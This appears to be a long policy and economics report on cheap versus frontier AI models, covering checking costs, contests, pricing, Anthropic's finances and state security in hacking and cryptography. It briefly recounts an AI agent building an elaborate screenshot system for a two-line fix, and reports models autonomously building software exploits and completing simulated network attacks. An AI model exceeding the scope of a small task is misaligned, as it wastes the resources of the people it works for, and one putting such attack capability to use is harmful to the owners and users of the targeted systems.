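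On harder problems, an even smaller model found the right answer within 256 attempts 88% of the time, but the accuracy of choosing its most common answer by vote levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Further votes only make the most common answer more certain to win, whether or not it is right.

AI judges make many of the same mistakes. A third of the wrong answers in one of Iyengar's datasets fooled at least six of eight judges. Bay and Yearick cite a study in which nine judges' errors overlapped so much that their votes were worth about two independent ones. Erol and colleagues found that voting and asking a model to revise its own answer usually didn't improve results enough to justify the cost.

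The budget matters too. With very little to spend, Iyengar could afford three attempts from the small Llama model, which solved 36% of the problems, but not one from the large model. With more to spend, relying on the strongest model was close to the best choice. Most of these experiments used small models from 2024. Today's cheap models are far better, so the percentages are out of date, but the limits set by a poor checker still apply.

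### When a person has to check

If a person has to check every attempt, the expected cost of a finished task is (price + checking cost) / success rate. In an invented example, one model costs $1 an attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, and another costs $10 and succeeds 85% of the time.

| Cost of each check | Cheap model, per finished task | Better model, per finished task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1.67 | $11.76 |
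| $21 | About $36 | About $36 |
| $40 | $68 | $59 |

The better model can save at most 29% in this example, however much a check costs, because it only cuts the average number of attempts from 1.67 to 1.18. Its advantage also shrinks as both models improve at the same task. If they succeeded 95% and 98% of the time, the better model would be worth its price only if a check cost at least about $284.

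The cost of checking can make a cheaper model more expensive to use. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared the work of OpenAI's models with that of experienced professionals on tasks that took an expert nearly seven hours on average. The expert cost $361 a task, and reviewing a model's work cost $86. An attempt by GPT-4o cost about 7 cents and beat the professional's work 12.5% of the time, while an attempt by GPT-5 cost about 76 cents and won 39% of the time. With reviews included, a finished task cost roughly $690 with GPT-4o and $220 with GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore cost about a third as much per finished task, despite costing 11 times as much per attempt.

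OpenAI sells these models, but its method probably understates their usefulness. An attempt counted as a success only if it beat the professional's work, and other experts later judged many of GPT-5's failures acceptable. But the calculation leaves out the cost of disastrous mistakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that review time limits how much any model can speed up the work. If reviews on these tasks took as long as they did for GPT-5, even a model that never failed would make the work at most 3.6 times as fast.

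A model could get past that limit if it were reliable enough for people to stop checking. Lijo gives an example in which finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it means losing 10 hours later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Getting below that rate could be worth far more than a lower price. In the invented example, skipping a $40 check would save more than four times the $9 difference between the models. But a company would first have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% sure that the error rate was that low.

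Until then, Lijo expects a better model to make checked work faster but no more accurate, because people who know a model makes fewer errors will check its work less. They may also trust it too much. Lijo told an AI reviewer that drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did. The reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the drafts, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment involved no human reviewers, who might behave differently.

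### When the aim is to beat an opponent

Proving a theorem is an absolute task, meaning that success depends on a fixed standard. A proof is valid or invalid whatever anyone else does. In a contest, success depends on being better or earlier than someone else.

A quality gap between two models that hardly matters when the work only has to be good enough can matter a lot when the work has to beat a rival's. Mozilla reports that Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 points on a rating of professional work that uses Elo, the system for ranking chess players. With that lead, graders should prefer Fable 5's work about 63% of the time. A firm that just needs a usable report may lose little by choosing K3. But a firm that uses K3 to write bids for contracts against a rival using Fable 5 would lose nearly two in three if clients judged the bids as the graders would.

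The firm could write two bids with K3 and submit the better one. If bid quality varies as Elo ratings usually assume, and the firm can tell which bid is better, it would win about 54% of the time. But its rival could also write two bids, and would then win 63% of the time again. Extra attempts give an advantage only to the side that can make more of them, so the advantage may go to whoever has more chips.

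There is little direct evidence on contests between AI models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites experiments with the board game Hex, in which more computation during play can make up for less training. The same may be true of other contests, but Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, which make it easy for a program to judge its own moves.

Speed sometimes matters more than having the best model. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. An attacker only needs a model that can finish an attack before the update arrives, even if Mozilla has a better one. Mozilla might protect users more by shortening the delay than by using a better model.

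### Sorting real tasks

Most jobs contain more than one kind of task.

| Task | Main kind | What limits cheap attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Proof search | Absolute, checked by computer | Whether the model can find the proof at all |
| Routine customer service | Absolute, partly checked by people | The cost of sending a wrong answer |
| Software | Absolute, checked by computer and then by people | The time it takes to review the code |
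| Finding software flaws | Absolute at first, then a contest | False alarms, then the opponent's speed |
| Military planning | Mostly a contest | The enemy's response |

Many cheap attempts work best in proof search, because a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, almost never accepts a wrong proof. A million failed attempts therefore waste only computing. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. For the hardest problems, such as the Millennium Prize problem that AI recently solved, a cheap model's chance of success on each attempt, q, may be zero.

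In customer service, the customer sees only one answer, so repeated attempts help only if the company can choose the right one before sending it, for example by checking an order number against its records. But many questions are easy enough for a cheap model to answer the first time. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares this with air travel, where supersonic airliners never caught on because halving the flight time wasn't worth the much higher cost. The comparison fits refund requests better than unusual complaints from angry customers, which a cheap model may have to pass to a person.

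Passing tests is not enough to show that AI-written software is good. METR (2026) asked software maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed the tests, and the maintainers would have rejected about half. The changes came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025, which had no chance to respond to criticism as a human programmer would. Companies therefore need people to check much of this work, which favours better models for difficult jobs. For simple jobs, a better model can be a waste. Raffel retells a story in which Claude Fable built its own system for taking screenshots of an app to fix a small display bug with two lines of code.

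Two security companies disagree about how well cheap models find software flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight cheap models the piece of code containing one of the best-known flaws Mythos Preview had discovered, and all eight found it. Fort concludes that "a thousand adequate detectives" searching everywhere will find more than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. But finding the right piece of code had been most of the work. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports a test in which five models, including three from leading American companies, were given the whole file. None fully identified the flaw in eight attempts each, and none found a second flaw that Mythos had discovered.

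Fort's company, AISLE, later showed that cheap models can do some of the searching. Its *System Over Model* reports that a simple program using small models scanned a whole codebase and found new flaws in the FreeBSD operating system, which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. AISLE and Semgrep both sell security tools, so AISLE gains if the system around a model matters most, and Semgrep gains if models need help from code scanners.

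False alarms are a bigger obstacle to cheap attempts. When Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the code three times each, only one recognised all three times that the flaw was gone. If an expert has to investigate every alarm, the investigations could make a thousand cheap attempts very expensive. A working attack would confirm a flaw automatically, but Anthropic found that producing one costs about ten times as much as finding the flaw. Once attackers are searching the same code, the defender also has to find and repair each flaw before they use it.

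Military planning includes some absolute tasks. A computer can check whether a supply schedule gets fuel to every unit on time, so a cheap model could try thousands of schedules. Deciding where to attack is a contest, and nobody can fully check that decision until the enemy responds. Planners can rank their options in a simulation, but the best of 10,000 plans may score highest because of a mistake in the simulation. This becomes more likely as they try more plans.

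### Whether contests will matter more

On an absolute task, cheap models eventually become good enough, and then a better model adds little. This doesn't happen in a contest, because opponents improve too. So as AI gets better, contests could make up a growing share of the work that needs the best model. But better models also make new absolute tasks possible, such as proving theorems that earlier models couldn't, and these tasks could grow just as fast.

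Each year, researchers could sample what companies and governments use the newest models for and record whether success in each case depended on beating an opponent. If contests are becoming more important, fields such as security, litigation and trading should account for a growing share of that use, while companies with routine work switch to cheaper models.

They could also test models against each other in simulated hacking, negotiations and war games. For each new leading model, they would measure how many attempts a model six months older needs per attempt by the new one to win half the time. In the bidding example, the number is about 1.7. If it stays there, a model at half the price can keep up by making twice as many attempts. If it rises to 10 and then 100 over successive generations, while older models remain only a few times cheaper, low prices will no longer make up for weaker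 models in contests.

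## What customers pay for, and who pays for the next frontier model

Kimi K3, an open model released in July 2026, costs less than a third as much per token as the best closed models. Many businesses have moved routine work to cheaper models. Yet Anthropic, which charges some of the highest prices, earned twelve times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier.

### List prices in late 2026

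The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) by Solvimon, which sells billing software and last checked the prices on November 25. Solvimon still listed the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as only announced, but Moonshot had already published them. The final column gives the monthly bill for 30 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens.

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
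|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | $8 | $40 | $1,440 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 | $20 | $720 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (from December 1) | Closed | $4 | $20 | $720 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open since November 4 | $2 | $10 | $360 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Closed | $2 | $10 | $360 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Open | $0.70 | $2.10 | $84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | $0.66 to $1.32 | $1.98 to $3.96 | $79 to $158 |

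Kimi K3.1 Pro costs a quarter as much per token as Fable 5.2, but the same as the mid-priced closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some closed models are cheaper than any in the table. In October, OpenAI charged 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output on GPT-6 Luna, according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026). So frontier laboratories also compete at low prices, and a customer who wants a cheap model doesn't necessarily need an open one.

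Kimi K3 also uses many more tokens per task than GPT-5.6. In tests by Artificial Analysis that Solvimon cites, comparable tasks cost 50–70% more on Kimi K3, although the two models had similar prices per token.

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen very quickly. Mozilla calculates that the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, now costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier, a fall of about two-thirds a year. But GPT-4 is far less capable than today's models, and the price of higher levels of ability may be falling at a different rate.

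The most capable models have become cheaper too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June at $10 and $50, less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price a fifth below that. After Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic cancelled a planned price rise for Sonnet 5 and set Opus 5.5's price 20% below Opus 5's. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol's input 60% below the launch price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Competition from Kimi may have caused some of these cuts, but the models have also become cheaper to run. The venture capitalist Tunguz reports that OpenAI has halved its inference costs.

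Some of the Chinese companies raised their prices. On August 16, DeepSeek raised its output price by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. Moonshot used to sell Kimi K2.6 for $0.95 and $4, but Kimi's *Model Pricing* says the company plans to retire the entire K2 series by the end of December. Moonshot's customers will then pay at least twice as much per token, though for a better model. Customers can't count on the earlier prices lasting if they were too low to cover the cost of developing new models.

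### More tokens for open models, more money for closed ones

Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August. That was twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March, although OpenAI's volume has probably grown since then. On OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one account, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights, and seven of those eight came from Chinese companies.

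The money is distributed very differently. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the quarter before and $1.4 billion a year earlier. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that revenue was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. The annual rate was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and above $65 billion in August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the October estimate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company left that figure blank in its November 2 filing for a planned sale of shares.

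These accounts don't include Fireworks, but we can make a rough comparison. Tunguz calculates that the six models behind 80% of OpenRouter's volume in one August week cost an average of 50 cents per million tokens. At that price, 40 trillion tokens a day would bring in $20 million a day, or about $7 billion a year. Even this estimate, which is probably too high because large customers get discounts, is only about a ninth of what Anthropic was earning in August.

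A small share of tokens can bring in most of the revenue because prices differ so much. From November 2025 to May 2026, about 84% of OpenRouter's tokens went to models that scored more than 10% below the best one available. If those tokens cost 50 cents per million and the other 16% cost $20, Tunguz's average price for Fable 5, the 16% would bring in 88% of the revenue. At $5 per million, they would still bring in about two-thirds.

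OpenRouter's figures exaggerate the share of cheap models, as Tunguz acknowledges, because they leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Revenue figures understate it, because a company that runs an open model on its own servers generates no token sales, however much the model is worth to it. So Anthropic's revenue is good evidence of what customers will pay for, but weak evidence of how much the economy gains from cheap models, which is the subject of Ding's diffusion theory.

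### Who pays for the best

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that use AI heavily. In the year to September, 74% of it came from 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 and averaged about $2.2 million. The other 40 million or so customers spent an average of about $230. Usage fees, rather than subscriptions, brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Programming is the clearest case of customers paying extra for ability. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, puts Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, at 54% of the business market for AI coding. Lambert wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that he would pay $2,000 a month for the coding agents he was using in early 2026, which is ten times the $200 price of Anthropic's most expensive Max plan.

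A better model is easier to justify when it helps someone whose time is expensive. Suppose an employee's agents use 30 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month. At the prices in the table, Fable 5.2 would cost $13,000 a year more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the employee is a programmer who costs the firm $200,000 a year, Fable covers its extra cost if the programmer gets 6.5% more done with it than with Kimi. If the employee costs $50,000, the gain has to be 26%.

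But even Anthropic's customers mostly buy its cheaper models. Tunguz cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, for the month after Fable 5's launch. Fable 5 accounted for 6% of the Anthropic tokens that Ramp's customers used and 11% of what they spent on Anthropic's models. The rest of the spending went to cheaper models such as Opus. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and office work. A laboratory's best model may still help to sell the others, by attracting customers or by producing methods and training data that improve them, but few customers seem to need it for most of their work.

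The most expensive model isn't always the best for the job. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on a test of business workflows, while Fable 5.2, which costs twice as much, scored 51.4%. Fable had a clear lead on difficult programming and scientific research.

There is less evidence about what security teams and scientists will pay. Tunguz considers security design one of the clearest cases in which the best model is worth its price. Cost is unlikely to put off many scientists. In September, Anthropic had about 950 agents search biological data for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens. Even if every token had been billed at Fable 5.2's output price, the total would have been $8,400, which is little compared with what a laboratory spends on staff and equipment. But Sacra notes that Anthropic doesn't separately report any significant revenue from scientific research.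 For now, revenue from programming and office work funds frontier models.

### Who switches

High-volume routine work is the easiest to move to a cheaper model, because the saving is large and the cheaper model is often good enough. Some customers have also moved programming work. Cursor, which makes a popular AI tool for programmers, built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This let Cursor control its costs and rely less on Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a competing product.

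Whether switching to a cheaper model is worthwhile depends on how much a firm spends on AI as well as the difference in price. Suppose a firm spends $60,000 rewriting its prompts, testing the new model and retraining staff, and the new model costs half as much. A firm that spends $10,000 a month on AI gets its money back after a year, when both models will be out of date. A firm that spends $1 million a month gets it back in four days. Large firms usually have more software to change, so the real difference in payback time is smaller, but the biggest customers still have the most to gain from switching. This matters for Anthropic because its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue.

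PitchBook argues that switching costs will protect Anthropic better than test scores. It expects leads on tests to fade within 6 to 12 months, whereas Claude Code is built into the systems that companies use to test and release software. Anthropic's net revenue retention of about 900% offers some support, since it means that existing customers spend on average about nine times as much as they did a year ago. But that increase reflects the growth of coding agents more than loyalty. A customer could spend nine times as much on Claude while giving an even larger share of its new work to another provider.

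Contracts don't lock in many customers. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to earn, less than it earned in the third quarter alone. In *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester advises buyers to avoid long contracts and consider using several models. Sacra reports that many companies already use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out.

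Customers sometimes switch for reasons other than price. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. When the US government barred foreigners from using Fable, Anthropic shut it off for everyone, which made European buyers wonder whether they could safely build on American models, according to Gradient Flow's *Open Models Will Absorb Most of the AI Spend*. A company that runs an open model on its own servers avoids both problems.

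Running open models has its own difficulties. In a survey of about 1,400 developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. The most common complaints were the cost of computers (27%) and concerns about security, privacy or compliance (26%), while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla's technology chief has called the company's report partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which is a reason for caution about the 17%. The finding about production, however, goes against Mozilla's interests. Hosts such as Fireworks remove some of these obstacles by running Kimi K3 on American servers and keeping none of the customer's data.

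Many companies can combine models through routing, in which software sends different parts of a job to different models. An expensive model might plan the work and check the result, while a cheap one does everything in between. If a firm sends 80% of its output tokens to a model that costs $10 per million and keeps Fable 5.2 for the other 20%, its average price falls from $40 to $16 per million.

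Anthropic's income from those million tokens drops from $40 to $8 if the firm uses Kimi as its cheap model, but only to $16 if it uses Anthropic's own Sonnet 5.5, which has the same list price. Frontier laboratories therefore have a good reason to sell cheap models too, even though this makes prices fall faster.

### Two markets or one commodity

Lambert thinks both kinds of model will do well because they serve different markets. People who depend on coding agents will keep paying for the best, just as many people buy an iPhone even though an Android phone would do. The closed labs design the model, the software around it and the servers together, which makes their product better and harder to copy. He expects OpenAI and Anthropic each to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years.

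Lambert expects open models to grow more slowly but spread more widely. A business finds one that is good enough for a particular task, sets it up and has little reason to replace it. Because several companies can host the same weights, none of them can charge much more than its costs. He still expects the open-model economy to become more valuable than OpenAI and Anthropic combined, with the income spread among many firms. Lambert builds open models himself, so the part of his forecast that favours closed laboratories goes against his interests.

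Others think AI models will become a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price because one supplier's product is about as good as another's. Gradient Flow bets that open models will absorb most of the world's spending on AI. It argues that a closed model keeps its lead for only two to six months before a cheaper one matches it, which is too short a time to charge high prices. Tunguz similarly expects each new frontier model to attract fewer customers than the last, because more of them will already have a model that is good enough. Tunguz invests in AI applications, so he benefits when models are cheap.

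The two forecasts agree about routine work but disagree about whether demand for better models will run out. Lambert expects laboratories to find new work for better models, or to compete on speed once extra intelligence stops helping. The evidence so far supports his view. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, or 47%, between the second and third quarters, even though price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%.

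A company selling a commodity wouldn't expect that, but it is too early to rule out the commodity argument. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus line on September 22, eight days before the quarter ended, and cut the price of its Fable line later, so the full effect will appear only in its fourth-quarter results. Its growth has also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter. Lambert himself expects laboratories to release their best models to other companies' software later than to their own products, partly to prevent distillation, which would give customers who build on those models another reason to choose open ones.

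### How low prices could slow the frontier

Sales of today's models help pay for the next ones, so a price war could slow progress at the frontier. In the third quarter, for example, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, or 58% of its revenue. It made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had to rent $5 billion of compute at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts. Leaving out share-based pay and charitable donations, it made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% in the second quarter. If its prices had been 15% lower and usage had stayed the same, that profit would have disappeared.

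Customers would probably use the models more if they were cheaper, but the extra use would require more chips. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of its compute serves customers. If the share is half, the company had about $12 billion left in the third quarter after paying to run its models. Use would then have to rise about 40% after a 20% price cut to leave as much for research and everything else. Anthropic can achieve that increase while use grows by half in a quarter, but not if growth slows to a few per cent.

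Anthropic has also signed contracts to spend $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months from September 30, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. After that, the payments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in other compute payments.

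The company isn't about to run out of money. At the end of September it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and over the first nine months of the year its operations brought in more cash than they used. Even with no revenue, it could cover the next year's compute commitments from its savings, but it would need much higher sales or new investors to pay for the years after that.

Those investors are buying more than a share of today's sales. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and says that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors who believe that AI will soon improve itself may pay for frontier training even while prices are falling, but if they lose that belief, they could stop funding it even while customers are happy.

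The companies that build the data centres share the financial risk. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, so Google would lose money as both an investor and a supplier if Anthropic got into financial trouble. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that Google also planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion.

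A price war could therefore affect cloud companies and their lenders as well as the laboratories. If the laboratories' revenue fell short, they might delay or renegotiate their contracts with cloud companies, which would then have less income to repay their debts. Lenders would then charge more to finance the next data centre or refuse to finance it. The chips already in use would keep running, perhaps under new owners, so the first effect would be on models planned for a year or two later. The United States could lose its lead this way even if China's progress did not speed up.

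### Where else the money could come from

Lower prices can increase total spending. If the price of a token halves and customers buy three times as many, they spend 50% more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the nineteenth century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. AI has probably followed this pattern so far, since revenue has grown enormously while prices have fallen. Gradient Flow warns companies that their AI bills may rise even as each task gets cheaper. But if the extra demand goes to open models, Fireworks and the chipmakers may benefit while the frontier laboratories get none of the extra spending.

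Some frontier developers also depend less on selling AI. Google can fund Gemini with advertising revenue, and it designs its own chips. A long price war might leave Google as one of the few companies able to train frontier models. That would reduce competition at the frontier more than it would slow progress, at least at first.

The cheap competitors also have financial problems. Another Interconnects article by Lambert describes Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai as precariously placed to pay for increasingly expensive training. When these laboratories publish their best models, other companies can sell them too, which makes it harder for the laboratories to earn money. Moonshot's licence is meant to recover some of this lost income from large hosts. The price rises at DeepSeek and Moonshot are consistent with a need for more income.

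Chinese laboratories may nevertheless last longer than their revenue would lead us to expect. Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, points out that most of the compute behind a frontier model goes into research, not the final training run. Since the leading Chinese laboratories publish their models, each can avoid repeating some of the others' research. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, adds that the laboratories may receive state subsidies, which outsiders can't fully measure.

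But if these laboratories depend heavily on distillation, a price war that stopped American companies from training better models would hurt the Chinese ones too, because they would have less to copy. Progress at the frontier would slow and the gap would shrink. Tunguz instead expects competition to speed up innovation. He points to Moonshot, which developed a new method for handling long texts, and to the many companies now trying to match Fable.

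If laboratories cut off everyone who might be copying their models, they would lose some customers who pay well. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms provided 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. The company doesn't say how much of this came from distillation.

Governments could pay for the frontier if customers and investors didn't. The $70 billion that Anthropic owes for compute over the next year is less than a tenth of what the United States spends on defence. A government that thought a lead was vital to its security could afford that, just as it pays for submarines that no private customer would buy. It would probably want something in return, such as better hacking tools or a delay before anyone else could use the model. Government funding would therefore preserve the frontier's strategic value more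 reliably than its commercial value. The money could also come too late, because a government might not act until a laboratory was in trouble, and experienced researchers might have left by then.

### Figures that would show whether price is winning

The most useful figure would be the share of spending that goes to near-frontier models, including both direct sales and sales through services like OpenRouter. Ramp could calculate this for its customers by sorting their payments by how far each model was behind the frontier on the day of purchase. A rising share for models more than four months behind would mean customers were increasingly choosing price over ability. Token counts can't show this, because a firm can send nine-tenths of its tokens to a cheap model and still spend most of its money on an expensive one.

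Laboratories could also report the cost of running models for customers separately from the cost of research. If a laboratory's profit per token holds steady while its prices fall, it is passing on lower costs, but if that profit shrinks with every new open model, competition is reducing the money it has for training. Anthropic will have to publish its results regularly once it sells shares to the public, but the accounts it has released so far don't separate the two costs.

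Its fourth-quarter results will be an early test. Price cuts reduced third-quarter revenue by $600 million, or about 3%. If that reduction rises to 15% or 20% and use grows by less than 25%, the commodity argument will look much stronger. If revenue again grows by 40% or more after the autumn's price cuts, customers are still finding enough new work to justify paying for the best models.

Independent hosts of open models don't have to recover the cost of training, so they can keep selling published models cheaply even if Moonshot and DeepSeek raise their own prices. But someone has to pay to train the next open model. If the Chinese laboratories keep raising prices or stop publishing their best work, they probably set their low prices in 2025 and early 2026 to win customers and couldn't afford to keep prices that low.

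## What a state loses by falling behind

A state whose rival has a better AI model could lose secrets, control of its networks or a war. A company with a weaker model may lose customers, but it can usually switch to a better model, while a state may have nobody to buy one from. How much the state loses depends on whether its rival can use the better model before the lead runs out.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) considers a world in which AGI exists or soon will. It concludes that building AGI first would not automatically make the United States or China dominant. The winner would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS lists five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and the political effects that follow.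 The last two could leave the leader worse off than the follower.

CNAS describes this as informed speculation, since nobody has AGI to observe. The evidence is firmer for hacking and cryptography, where AI has already produced results.

### Hacking

Anthropic describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software entirely by itself. In April 2026 the company gave it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to the Anthropic study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In one month, Firefox's developers fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs as in an average month of 2025. A Chinese analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had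 a Gatling gun.

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before anyone can download a similarly capable model without the same safeguards. After Mythos Preview, defenders had less than five months to prepare. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The best American models had improved since April, and government and independent tests put GLM-5.3 four to seven months behind them.

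A few more months can help defenders a lot. Suppose they find 10,000 flaws at once and can repair 1,500 a month. If the open model arrives after a little less than five months, they have repaired about 7,000, and attackers can use the model to look for the other 3,000. With a lead of seven months, they would have repaired all 10,000. But a repair protects only the people who install it, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes.

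The leader could also spend those months attacking. If its spies get into a rival's network in May, they may still be there in December, when the rival has a similar model. A short lead in models can therefore give a longer advantage in espionage. However, a government can't fully exploit the same flaw for both defense and attack, because once the software's maker repairs it, the government's own spies can't use it against users who have installed the repair.

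Cheaper models are likely to threaten weakly defended targets first. In the test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if it were directed to and given access. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on a more varied set of 13 attack scenarios, and the model completed three of them at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). No defenders tried to stop the attack in the first test, so neither government should assume that these models could defeat a well-guarded ministry.

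*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Nathan Lambert's observation on October 6 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to the model, more than a month after its weights came out. Lambert, who builds open models himself, thinks this weakens the case for banning them. The lack of public reports is some evidence against the immediate wave of attacks that people feared, but victims often take months to discover a break-in and may never learn which model the attacker used.

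In the CNAS report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese models mainly by what they can do, not by how far they trail American models. If a Chinese model can shut down a water company, the company is no safer because an American model could do it faster. Remler thinks policy based on rankings makes governments complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. Remler is right that a model's capabilities determine the size of the danger, but the American lead still determines how long the water company has to prepare.

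### Codes

A weakness in a widely used encryption method is harder to fix than a flaw in a browser, because banks, armies and equipment makers have to replace the method in many different systems. Governments are already moving to encryption that should resist quantum computers, including methods based on mathematical structures called lattices.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers reporting results about lattice codes that an unreleased Claude model had produced. One describes a new attack on some lattice codes; the attack would need a quantum computer. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice code. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the two main American standards. The panel expects the attack to improve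 but advised everyone to keep moving to the new codes. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

Other discoveries remain unpublished. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that these concern codes now in use and are separate from the lattice results. US officials responded by urging a faster switch to new codes, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The New York Times then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on codes and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it could have both defensive and offensive reasons for wanting secrecy.

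Anthropic and OpenAI had already told the government about the weaknesses they found. In the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

Knowing about such a weakness helps a state most while no other state knows about it. The state can read messages that its rival believes are secret, and can start protecting its own. When the rival finds the weakness too, it will stop sending secrets in the broken code and may begin reading any that the first state still sends in it.

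If a rival has a 10% chance of finding the weakness each month, it has a 47% chance of finding it within six months and a 72% chance within a year. If finding it mainly takes a good enough model, a rival four months behind might find it only about four months after the leader. That may be long enough for the leader to read some valuable messages, but not to replace a code used by a whole economy. So the leader would be vulnerable too, and might do better to warn everyone early.

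In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. The case still shows an advantage of having the leading companies. The US government heard about the weaknesses from the people who found them, while other governments may not know which of their codes to replace first. There is no public evidence that any state has used the discoveries to read another's messages.

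### Drones, factories and soldiers

If a better model designs a better drone, someone still has to test it, buy it, build it and train soldiers to use it before an army can benefit. The factory needs parts and electricity, and commanders have to change their plans to use the new weapon.

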